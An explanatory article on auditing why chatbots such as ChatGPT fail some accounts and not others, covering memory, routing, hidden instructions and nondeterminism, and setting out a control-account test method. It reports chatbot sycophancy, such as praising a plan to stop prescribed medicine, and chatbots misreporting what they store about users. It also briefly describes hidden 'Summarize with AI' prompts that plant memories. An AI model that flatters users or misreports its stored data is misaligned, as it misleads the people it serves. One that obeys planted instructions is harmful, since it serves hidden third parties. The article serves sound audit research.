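# Account-specific and system-wide failures in deployed AI models: what control accounts can show

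## Why the same prompt can get different answers on different accounts

An AI chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can give two people different answers to the same question. Its operator stores information about each user and passes some of it to the underlying model along with the question. Other parts of the system are the same for all users, and a few vary by chance. So when a chatbot fails one person, for instance by stating something false or praising a dangerous plan, the cause may be the information stored about that person or the system everyone uses. Investigators can look into this by sending the same prompts from other accounts and comparing the answers. The account on which someone first reported the failure is the affected account, and the others, which differ from it in known ways, are control accounts.

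In early 2026, two colleagues working on a project that used OpenAI's API (the interface programs use to send requests to a model) wondered whether they could make the model reason for longer before it answered. One asked ChatGPT, which said no. The other asked essentially the same question from a different account, and ChatGPT correctly said yes and pointed to the right part of the API. But the wording of the two questions differed a little, the accounts may have had different settings and chat histories, and a chatbot's answers also vary from one attempt to the next on a single account. With only one answer from each account, the colleagues couldn't tell which of these mattered.

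### From the text box to the answer

A prompt passes through several layers of software, and any of them can change the answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists nine. Providers publish little about how these layers vary between accounts, so outsiders have to infer some of it from what each layer does.

| Layer | What happens there | How it varies between accounts |
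|---|---|---|
| Input handling | The product turns the typed text into a request | Shared |
| Login and routing | The system identifies the account and picks a server, model version and experimental group | Plan tied to the account; much of the rest assigned by chance |
| User context | The system adds memory, custom instructions and the conversation so far | Tied to the account |
| Provider's instructions | The system adds hidden text about how the model should behave | Mostly shared; some parts may depend on settings or experimental group |
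| Sampling settings | These fix how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and how long the model reasons | Settings mostly shared; each draw is chance |
| Serving software | Schedulers group requests and run them on hardware | Software shared; the machine and the group of requests are chance |
| Model weights | The trained network computes the answer | Shared by all accounts on the same model version |
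| Tools | The model may search the web, open files or run code | Tools shared; connected apps and search terms can depend on the account |
| Output processing | Filters and formatting change what appears on screen | Mostly shared |

Routing can make a random difference look specific to an account. Companies test a change on a random group of users and compare them with the rest (an A/B test), and an account usually stays in its group for as long as the experiment runs. A difference caused by random assignment can therefore appear every day on one account and never on another.

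User context and the provider's instructions both reach the model as text. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the provider's software combines the prompt with the provider's standing instructions, the current conversation and the stored memories, then sends them all as a single input, the context window. This kind of memory does not retrain the model for each user. Two people using the same model version share the same weights, but the text around their question differs.

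The layers around a model can affect its answers even without any personal data. In spring 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues put identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the public websites and the API, with memory and other personalisation switched off. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites. The widest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The test gives the model two versions of a personal dispute with the moral roles reversed and checks whether it sides with the writer both times. Haiku did so far more often on the website. So if a failure on the website disappears when someone repeats the prompt over the API, that doesn't show the failure is specific to the user's account.

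The researchers also tried to recreate the websites' behaviour on the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions brought the consistency of repeated answers close to the websites' level but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers could not see the serving software or confirm that the website and API ran the same weights, so they do not attribute the gap to any one layer. Outsiders commonly face such limits. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), audits of language models concentrate on the models themselves or on finished applications, and auditors have limited access to some elements of the platform.

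Blank accounts on the same plan behaved similarly. Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran 200 questions from a social-bias benchmark three times on each of three accounts per provider. For two Claude models and one Gemini model, the accounts' scores stayed within about a point of each other. On ChatGPT, one account scored 90.7% and the other two about 94%. A spread that wide would occur by chance roughly one time in twelve, so it is weak evidence of a routing difference. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a coarse measure that would miss differences in tone or willingness to flatter.

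### What account state contains

Account state is everything the system holds about a user that can reach the model. The user chooses a plan and can write custom instructions (standing guidance on what the model should know and how it should respond) and pick a preset personality, such as ChatGPT's "Nerdy". The provider may infer other parts, such as the user's age. Much of the rest is memory, meaning notes or summaries from earlier chats that the product adds to later chats.

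Two ChatGPT accounts may run different memory systems on the same day, regardless of what memories each one holds. ChatGPT's memory has had three main versions. According to OpenAI's mid-2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, the first appeared in April 2024 and kept a list of saved memories, which were short notes the model wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". A year later, ChatGPT also began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. A background process that OpenAI calls dreaming goes through the chat history and condenses it. The 2026 version builds on that process and revises its notes as time passes, so a planned trip is later recorded as a past one. OpenAI released this version first to paying users in the United States, and some users can switch back to the old list.

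OpenAI illustrates the effect with a question about flash equipment for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT returned a general checklist and left the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it named the user's camera, housing and lights and recommended a specific trigger. OpenAI chose the example to advertise the feature, but memory can make an answer worse in the same way, because a few stored lines effectively change the question.

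Memory is also wider than the list a user can inspect. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current help page, includes uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among its sources, depending on plan and region. Several details on that page complicate any comparison of accounts:

- ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve a response, so memory can affect one prompt and leave the next alone.
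- Memory can shape the terms of a web search. Two accounts may then answer from different web pages.
- The memory summary leaves things out, and the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it.
- Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.
- Switching memory off does not stop OpenAI from using some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. A tester who is looking into a conversation about self-harm, say, cannot assume that the switch removes all history.

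Private chats don't always exclude information saved to an account. Jazlan and colleagues describe them as cut off from earlier memories, but ChatGPT's temporary chats can now use existing memories and custom instructions unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the conversation starts.

Outsiders can also try to add to a chatbot's memory. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies that had put hidden prompts into "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts instructed chatbots to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. The article also describes tests by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology in which deleted memories sometimes resurfaced.

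### Who writes the memories, and who knows about them

ChatGPT nearly always saves memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat records of 80 users who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The records mark each time ChatGPT called its memory tool, which gave 2,050 entries from 65 of the users. Only 84 of these entries (4%) followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something.

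That count relies on trigger words. The paper's examples are all English, while 48 of the 80 donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the researchers may have missed some requests, but they would have had to miss a great many to change the overall finding. The finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which defines saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", although OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere that ChatGPT also saves things unasked. Now that a background process writes many of the memories, the share that users request has probably shrunk further.

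The entries cover much more than names and dietary preferences. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify them, and it labelled 28% as containing personal data and 52% as containing psychological content, such as goals, beliefs or feelings. Such entries can give a model a lot to adapt to. For example, one recorded that the user "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT".

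The notes are mostly true, though this is less clear than the headline figure suggests. The researchers describe 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users wrote, but they measured this by word overlap with the user's whole history, which is a lenient standard. When GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the conversation, it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% may be sound, because the judge could not see files that users had uploaded. In other cases, ChatGPT read too much into a request. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That error is harmless, but a similar one would matter more if someone asked about symptoms on behalf of a friend.

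A person who reports a failure often cannot say what is unusual about their account, and may not know that it has saved notes. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users in the United States in April and May 2025 and asked whether they knew that ChatGPT kept a memory bank, the list of saved notes. Of these users, 68% did not know, and neither did 55% of those whose banks contained notes. The researchers recruited online and in equal numbers from four groups (Black and White women and men), so these figures are not estimates for all users, and awareness may have grown since.

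Asking the chatbot what information it has about the user does not help much. In the same study, ChatGPT said it did not have the user's name in 39% of cases where the user had typed it into the custom instructions. When the user had not entered a name there, ChatGPT still gave one 24% of the time, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong. One participant reported that nothing in the saved memories was true.

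### Where a fault appears and where its cause lies

A user sees where a failure appears. Finding the cause is a separate job, and four terms keep the two apart.

- An account-specific failure appears on some accounts and not on others given the same prompts. The term implies nothing about the cause.
- A user-adaptive defect is a failure that occurs because the model responds to account state.
- A system-wide fault is a fault in something accounts share, such as model weights, common instructions or serving software, even if only some accounts show it.
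- A conditional fault is a system-wide fault that shows mainly when a certain account state is present.

| | Cause tied to the account | Cause in something accounts share |
|---|---|---|
| Appears on some accounts | A false memory leads to advice for the wrong city (user-adaptive defect) | A model prone to sycophancy endorses whatever opinion it finds in memory (conditional fault, and also a user-adaptive defect); or a faulty server handles only some accounts' requests |
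| Appears on every account tested | All the accounts carry the same harmful state, such as a memory planted by the same web button | A bad model update changes the answers for everyone (system-wide fault) |

Every case in the top row is an account-specific failure, so a user's statement that "it only happens on my account" does little to distinguish between them. The lower-left case rarely occurs by accident, but a careless tester can create it by copying the affected account's memory into the control accounts. If that memory contains the cause, the failure may appear on every account, and the tester may wrongly blame the model.

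Most of the confusion arises because user-adaptive defects and conditional faults overlap. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief because that belief is stored in memory. The failure is user-adaptive because it depends on account state. It is also a conditional fault, because the tendency to agree comes from weights that every account uses, and other people with strong opinions in memory will encounter it too. By contrast, OpenAI gives an example of a stale memory in which a user who has returned home to California asks for takeaway places that are still open and gets a list of places in Singapore. In that case, the model made sensible use of a note that was no longer true.

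A rough test can separate errors in the stored data from errors in how the model uses it. If the answer would be a good one were everything stored about the user correct, the stored data is at fault. If not, the problem is in how the model uses the data. This test does not settle every case, because accounts share the software that writes the stored notes. One wrong entry is a problem with one account, and its owner can delete it. But if thousands of accounts hold stale or invented entries, the memory software has a system-wide fault that cleaning up a single account will not repair.

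### Where the method comes from

Researchers adapted the comparison of accounts from tests for racial discrimination. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect bias in housing. In later versions, researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names that suggested different races, or hired testers to apply in person. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed auditing online platforms in a similar way and set out five designs, one of which they called the sock puppet audit. A sock puppet is an account or simulated user that a researcher runs to see how a system treats that kind of user. Programs are easier to match than human testers, who always differ in more than the one trait under study. Sandvig and colleagues also warned that individual trials on a personalised system are unlikely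 to give a broad picture of how it treats its users, and they called for large numbers of tests. Researchers were already using the technique by then, and the *List of algorithm audits* includes a 2012 sock-puppet study of online pricing by Mikians and colleagues. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues later applied it to housing in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, using online profiles built to suggest particular demographic groups. Sandvig and colleagues preferred to pay real people to act as testers, largely because automated false accounts risked breaking US computer-misuse law and the platforms' terms of service. Chatbots' terms may also forbid the browser automation that a large test needs, as Wang, Baumann and colleagues note.

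## How to build a test with control accounts

In a test with control accounts, the tester repeats each prompt many times on every account and compares how often the answers fail. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the prompts and the definition of failure, then leave both alone.
2. Record the affected account's plan, settings and visible memory.
3. Set up control accounts that each differ from the affected account in a known way.
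4. Send each prompt from every account at the same moment, each time in a new chat.
5. Reduce the answers to plain text and remove anything that identifies the account.
6. Score the answers without knowing which account they came from.

Step 2 comes early because testing can change the account. Any prompt sent with memory switched on may leave a saved note that can affect later answers.

### Fixing the prompts and the definition of failure

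The tester should copy the failed prompt exactly, including any spelling mistakes, because tidying it up may remove part of the cause. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) found that Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, gave worse answers to questions in minoritised English dialects, and that typos made the problem worse.

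People can also introduce unwanted differences when they write two versions of a prompt that should differ in only one respect. Harvey and colleagues examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to test models for dialect bias. It pairs tweets in African American English with versions that crowdworkers rewrote in standard American English. The crowdworkers had instructions to keep nearly all swear words, but in more than 10% of pairs the original tweet had more of them. A model that responded badly to the original may have reacted to the swearing rather than the dialect.

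The definition of failure needs the same care, particularly for sycophancy, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 test messages that each invite a model to agree with a claim, and labelled in advance how well founded each claim was. They counted agreement as a failure only when the model did not challenge a claim that called for correction. An automated grader applied this definition and matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. A tester with a single reported failure can similarly write down, before seeing any control answers, what an acceptable answer must contain.

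The rules should also cover refusals and technical errors. In their audit of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, Wang and colleagues counted refusals as answers and resubmitted a prompt only when the page failed to produce a complete response. If a tester resubmits refused prompts until the chatbot answers, and does this more often on one account than another, their failure rates can't be compared.

### What each control account isolates

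| Control | What it shares with the affected account | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| New blank account | The product | Memory and chat history, and possibly plan, region, settings, model version and experimental group |
| Matched blank account | Product, plan, region, visible settings and selected model | Memory and chat history, the provider's inferences about the user, and possibly experimental group |
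| Affected account with memory switched off | Login, plan, settings and probably experimental group | Memory and past chats |
| New account with the affected account's memory or history (a transplant) | Memory or history, plus whatever the tester matches | Login, and possibly experimental group |
| New account with a placebo history | The presence of a history and, ideally, its length and topics | Login, the content of the history, and possibly experimental group |

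A new blank account is the easiest control to set up and the hardest to interpret, because it differs from the original account in many ways at once. Matching the two accounts rules out some of those differences as explanations. Region is one of the things to match, because models moderate content differently from place to place. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial geographic variation in more than 700,000 replies to sensitive questions, collected from 15 models queried from 12 locations. If a friend in another country tries the prompt and gets a different answer, the country may be the reason.

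Even a perfectly matched blank account can't show whether a failure comes from the user's stored data or from a new model version being tested on some accounts, which only the last three controls can do. Suppose a chatbot repeatedly praises one user's plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine, while a blank account with the same subscription and settings gets a proper warning. The chatbot's memory of the user might contain a note such as "prefers encouragement to criticism", or the provider might have randomly placed the account in a group trying out a new model version, and the blank account would get the warning in either case.

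Switching memory off on the affected account separates these two explanations by showing whether the failure needs the stored note. The praise should stop if the note is responsible, but continue if the new model version is, because the account is still in the experimental group. A transplant shows whether the note is enough to produce the failure elsewhere. If it is, the praise should appear in a new account that receives the note, even though that account probably won't be in the experimental group.

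The tester should switch memory off before deleting anything, since deletion may be impossible to reverse. If the failure stops when memory is off and returns when it is switched back on, a coincidental model update is a much less likely explanation. Custom instructions and the chosen personality can also cause failures, so the tester should remove and restore each of them separately.

A memory copied to a control account must be tested on the same model version. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, making about 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models either these conversations or memory profiles and asked for advice on personal disputes. Compared with the same questions without context, memory profiles increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and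 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. A tester who moved a troublesome memory to a different model might therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

### Choosing a placebo history

A transplant gives a blank account both the user's information and a long text before the question. A placebo history helps separate their effects. Jain and colleagues included synthetic conversations that did not come from any participant. These raised agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, compared with 25% for the participants' real conversations. With only a blank control, the researchers would have attributed the whole 25% to what the users had written.

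Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended this design. They wrote each test message for an invented persona, put different material before it, and tested 14 models under 13 conditions. The table shows how much inappropriate agreement changed compared with the message on its own.

| Material before the test message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the matching persona | +6.97 |
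| Profile of a different persona | Little change |
| Long conversation about unrelated maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Long conversation containing persona material, from the same or a different persona | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matching profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation from the same persona | +3.53 |

The technical conversation slightly reduced agreement, so length alone does not explain the rise. But another persona's conversation increased agreement, so a stranger's chats are not a neutral placebo. A tester who used only a stranger's chats could see the failure on both the transplant and the placebo account and conclude that the user's history played no special part, when personal conversation of any kind was contributing. Running two placebos is safer, one with neutral technical material and one with someone else's personal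 chats.

The same profile also had a much smaller effect when about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) separated it from the question. A transplant that carries over a short summary but leaves out the long history around it could therefore exaggerate the failure. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the personas were synthetic and the researchers supplied the context directly, these figures measure how sensitive the models are to such context, not how often products fail.

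Another person's history also tends to cover different topics. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using a small model that sorts news articles into 15 categories and can draw on six earlier articles linked to the user. The model was right 79.4% of the time with the user's own history, 74.5% with the history hidden and 69.2% with a random user's history. The estimated benefit of the user's own history was therefore 4.8 points when the test removed it and 10.1 when the test replaced it, because the wrong history made the model less accurate than no history.

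Most of that larger gap came from topic. When the researchers supplied only the category labels of the six articles, the gap between the user's own labels and a random user's was 86% as large as the original. When they assembled a false history from other users' articles with matching categories and similar text, the advantage of the real history fell to 0.9 points. Sorting news is very different from giving bad advice, and the size of these effects may not carry over, but any test that swaps histories can confuse the effect of the person with the effect of the topic. The same problem may affect the profile result of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, since a different persona's profile is also less likely to be relevant to the message.

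If the affected account is full of conversations about illness, the placebo should be too. An even closer placebo is the user's own history with only the suspect entries replaced. But a single entry may have very little effect alone. In the news experiment, replacing one or two of the six articles changed accuracy by at most about half a point, while replacing all six with a random user's articles lowered it by 10.1 points. A tester who swaps entries one at a time could find little effect from each and miss their combined effect.

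### Seeding memory on a new account

Researchers who work through an API can place any text before a question, but testers of a commercial chatbot usually have to hold conversations and let the product save its own memories. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this in *FORGETMENOT* on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They studied privacy, but their method of building accounts also works for studying bad advice.

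They began with two invented people, each with about 83 attributes such as health conditions, family relationships and finances. They chose rare but plausible values, which they call canary-inspired, so that a chatbot that later produced one had probably remembered it and not guessed. They also kept the details used to register the accounts separate from the personas. Then they fed the attributes to the accounts in two ways:

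- **Naive training** imitates ordinary use. The invented user works through about 13 conversations of 10 to 14 turns, asking for help with everyday tasks and mentioning the details along the way. Some messages contain typos and unfinished sentences. None of them asks the chatbot to remember anything.
- **Stealth memory injection** adds cues. The user pastes in a text, such as an email, that contains personal details alongside words like "remember", and in the next message asks for a summary or a rewrite.

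What the accounts stored varied with the training method and across the five products. After naive training, the researchers found evidence that ChatGPT had stored 80.7% of the attributes, Copilot 39.8% and Claude 31.3%. With the cues, the figures were 84.3%, 65.1% and 47.0%. Two accounts that have received identical conversations may therefore hold different memories, particularly on different products, so the tester has to check what each account stored before treating it as a copy of another.

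To check what the chatbot remembered, Jarin and colleagues read the visible memory list, asked the chatbot in general terms what it remembered, and asked about each attribute by name. On the naively trained ChatGPT accounts, the visible list contained 39.8% of the attributes, about half of what the three checks found together. A tester who copies only the visible list into a new account may therefore miss half the relevant memory. If the failure doesn't appear in the new account, the missing memory could be the reason. Replaying the original conversations is slower, but the product may then store what the list omits.

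A tester can use the audit's three memory settings to find out which kind of memory is responsible for a failure. In the first, the researchers kept everything in the account. In the second, they deleted the chat history but kept the persistent memory, which holds the facts the product has saved. In the third, they deleted both and waited 48 hours, since providers warn that deletion takes time. A failure that occurs in the second setting but not the third probably depends on the persistent memory.

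Accounts in the third setting, complete deletion, were not always clean. When the researchers asked about attributes by name, naively trained ChatGPT accounts gave the right value in 35.0% of answers with persistent memory in place and 26.7% after complete deletion. Claude's rate after deletion was 0.6% and Gemini's was zero, though both were higher on accounts trained with cues. The study covered only two personas and used only free accounts, so the exact rates are uncertain. But on ChatGPT at least, memory could still be the cause of a failure that persists after deletion. Testers can check for leftover memory by asking the cleaned account about some of the distinctive details it was given. They can also put the same questions to an account that never received those details, to measure how often a guess succeeds.

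### Sending the prompts

The audit by Wang and colleagues at Stanford has the most detailed published protocol for sending identical prompts to commercial chatbots. It ran from March to May 2026 on 11 new accounts: five on ChatGPT Enterprise, three on Claude Pro and three on Google AI Pro. Accounts with the same provider had the same plan and visible settings, and all requests came from one network. The researchers switched off memory, other personalisation features, and tools such as web search. Gemini had no switch for these tools, so every Gemini prompt began with a request not to search.

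The collection software worked as follows:

1. For each trial it opened Chrome with a newly created profile, so that no cookies or other browser data carried over. A person logged in by hand.
2. Before each prompt it opened a new chat and selected the model again.
3. It typed the prompt into the box. Pasting caused trouble because one website turned long pasted text into a file attachment.
4. A barrier held every session until all of them were ready, then released the prompt everywhere within seconds.
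5. It waited for two separate signs that the answer was complete and saved the whole page.
6. A later step extracted the answer and removed formatting, citations and labels, so that website and API answers went through the same scoring.

The barrier guards against model updates. If one account answers on Monday and another on Thursday, a change on Wednesday looks like a difference between the accounts. New chats matter too, because earlier answers in a conversation stay in the model's input and it may repeat them. The paper's main text describes a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes running 200 questions from the social-bias test in a single session, with earlier turns still present. When the researchers reran those questions in separate chats on two models, the scores barely changed. That is reassuring for multiple-choice questions but much less so for a conversation about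 someone's delusions, where one agreeable answer can make the next more likely.

Wang and colleagues' protocol needs two changes for a test with control accounts. They asked each question five times and rotated the trials across accounts so that no single account could dominate the result. This averaged out the differences between accounts, which suited their comparison of websites with APIs. A test with control accounts measures those differences, so every account should receive every prompt equally often, and the tester should rotate the computers and the order of the prompts instead. The second change is to turn memory off only on the controls that call for it.

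The method is slow because the researchers sent no more than 150 queries in any three-hour window, to avoid burdening the providers and triggering bot detection. Several people can run a small test without software by each opening a new chat, typing the same prompt and pressing Enter at an agreed time.

### Scoring without knowing the account

People who believe an account is faulty will tend to find faults in its answers, so scorers shouldn't know which account produced each answer. Klem and Peters (2026) give a good example in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and used GPT-4o to score the open-ended ones. Two people then checked a sample, seeing the prompt, the response and the scoring rules, but not which model had answered or whether the response came from a website or an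 API.

Blinding is harder when the answers are personalised. A reply that mentions the user's dog by name can reveal which account it came from, even in plain text. The tester can replace such details with neutral words before scoring. Afterwards, the tester can ask the scorers to guess which account each answer came from, and if they guess well, the blinding failed.

The choice of scorer can also change the result, as a study of content moderation shows. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the websites and the APIs. They used the same wording, sent every statement from the same place within one week in October 2025, and started a new conversation for each. With GPT-4o as the scorer, 18% of answers from each website were classed as moderated, compared with 9% from Gemini's API and 13% from ChatGPT's. The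 ChatGPT difference is only five statements and could easily be chance.

A separate classifier, which scored each answer by itself, labelled 82% of website answers and 58% of API answers as moderated. Both methods showed that the websites moderate more, but their estimates of how often differed more than fourfold. Claude Haiku's verdicts on which ChatGPT answer was more heavily moderated matched those of the human annotators only 14% of the time. A tester who relies on one automated judge should at least have people check a sample of its verdicts, and should use the same judge for every account.

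### Why the API is a poor control

An API request is cheap and quick and carries no personal history, but it is a flawed blank control because it bypasses much more than memory. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, all seven systems did better through the API, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points, with an average lead of 3.4.

The danger is clearest in the sycophancy test built from personal disputes. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both writers in about 27% of disputes through the API and 56% on the website, where the accounts weren't using memory. Someone comparing one user's Claude account with the API could find the account twice as sycophantic and blame its memory, even though every account on the website would have behaved the same way.

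The tester also cannot reliably correct for the difference. When Wang and colleagues added circulated copies of the websites' hidden instructions to their API requests, the average gap barely changed, and the scores on the dispute test show why. Each score is the percentage of disputes in which the model did not side with both writers, so higher is better.

| Model | API | API with hidden instructions | Website |
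|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

The instructions brought GPT 5.4 Thinking close to its website score, but they pushed Gemini well above its website score and moved Claude Opus further from its own. The circulated instructions may be out of date or incomplete, which could explain some of the mismatch, but an outside tester has nothing better to use. Changing how long the model reasons also helped little, making a significant difference to accuracy in only one of eight combinations of model and test.

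In other comparisons, results differ on whether the website or the API is worse. Klem and Peters generally found more sycophancy on the websites, but DeepSeek sided with both parties to a dispute in 43% of cases on its website and 82.3% through its API. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, simulated long conversations with vulnerable or curious users. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5's was more intense in ChatGPT, but the difference was smaller.

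The gap can also change over time. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which scores how far chatbots validate a pseudo-scientific claim, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web in November 2025. In a later round it still scored 75 through the API, while many of its web answers scored zero. A correction based on the first round would not have worked in the second.

APIs are still useful when every condition in the comparison uses the same one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues and Jain and colleagues could attribute changes in behaviour to the added context because they kept the rest of the set-up fixed. A tester can check a suspect memory in the same way, by sending the prompt through the API with the memory, without it and with a placebo. This is much faster than running the test through a website. If the memory changes the model's behaviour in the API, the next step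 is to repeat the comparison on accounts in the product where the user saw the failure.

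## Telling a real difference from chance

A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt on a single account, so two accounts that behave identically will still sometimes disagree. Suppose ChatGPT gets a certain question wrong 30% of the time for everyone. If two colleagues each ask it once, they will get one right and one wrong answer 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A tester therefore has to compare failure rates over many runs and know how much those rates can differ by chance.

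### Why one account gives two answers

Some of the variation in a model's answers is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

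Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

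This happens because computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change the model's probabilities. If two tokens are nearly tied, that change can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to software that adds in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

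Batching may not explain all the variation in outputs. Thinking Machines Lab holds that an identical batch always gives an identical result, but Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, found that the default software on Nvidia's H100 chip gave varying outputs even for a request processed alone. They also found that, of 188 queries asking a model to call a software function, two produced a different call when only the batch changed.

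Providers could remove this noise, but doing so would slow their systems. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, offer deterministic modes that operators largely reserve for debugging. In one of its measurements, a single request that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. Fixing the random seed would not remove the noise because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that numerical noise shifts the probabilities themselves, so it may also affect answers sampled at temperatures above zero.

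Neither kind of noise depends on which account sends the prompt. Server load changes over the day, which is another reason to send prompts from all accounts at once. The effect on accuracy seems small, though. In the Stanford audit by Wang and colleagues, the hour of the day explained at most about 0.1% of the variation in whether an answer was correct.

### How much background noise to expect

The same audit gives a rough measure of the total variation between runs. Its repeat agreement, the chance that two runs of one question are either both right or both wrong, averaged 94.8% in the chat products and 96.9% through the API. In the chat products, then, one run was right and the other wrong about one time in 19. The researchers rotated runs across accounts, so the chat figure already includes any differences between accounts.

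Agreement varied widely around the average. GPT 5.4 Thinking's agreement on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% on the website. On the sycophancy test built from personal disputes, website agreement ranged from 86.4% for GPT 5.3 Instant to 96.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement is also high partly because models nearly always get many of these questions right. A prompt that fails half the time has an agreement of 50%, and prompts that lead to complaints are probably closer to that level than typical exam questions are.

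It is safer to measure the noise on the prompt in question by comparing accounts set up identically (a same-condition comparison). Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran an equivalent test on models. Each of 40 model set-ups answered the same 180 questions twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The typical difference was about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, which is the number expected by chance. If it had excluded zero in ten, the intervals would have been too narrow to trust.

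### A model of the failure rate

Score each answer 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. A simple model then splits the score into five parts:

*failure = overall rate + account + prompt + (account × prompt) + noise*

The account term is how much more often one account fails across all prompts, and the prompt term is how much more often one prompt fails across all accounts. The account × prompt term, or interaction, is the extra failure that appears only when a particular account receives a particular prompt. Noise is the run-to-run variation described above.

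Here is an invented example:

| | Suspect prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Affected account | 50% | 5% |
| Control accounts | 10% | 4% |

The affected account's failure rate is 40 percentage points higher than the controls' on the suspect prompt, but only one point higher on other prompts. The remaining 39 points are the interaction between the account and the prompt. Without results from other prompts, the tester couldn't tell whether the account does badly on everything or just on this prompt. With only one run for each combination of account and prompt, the tester couldn't separate the interaction from noise.

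Different faults move different terms:

| Fault | Term it moves | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Bad model update for everyone | Overall rate, or prompt if it affects only some prompts | All accounts fail more than before, with no gap between them |
| Faulty server that always handles the same accounts | Account | Those accounts fail more on many unrelated prompts |
| Faulty server that receives requests at random | Overall rate and noise | Every account fails now and then |
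| False memory | Account × prompt | The account fails on prompts that touch on the memory |
| Sycophantic model that endorses stored opinions | Account × prompt | The same pattern, on any account with such opinions |

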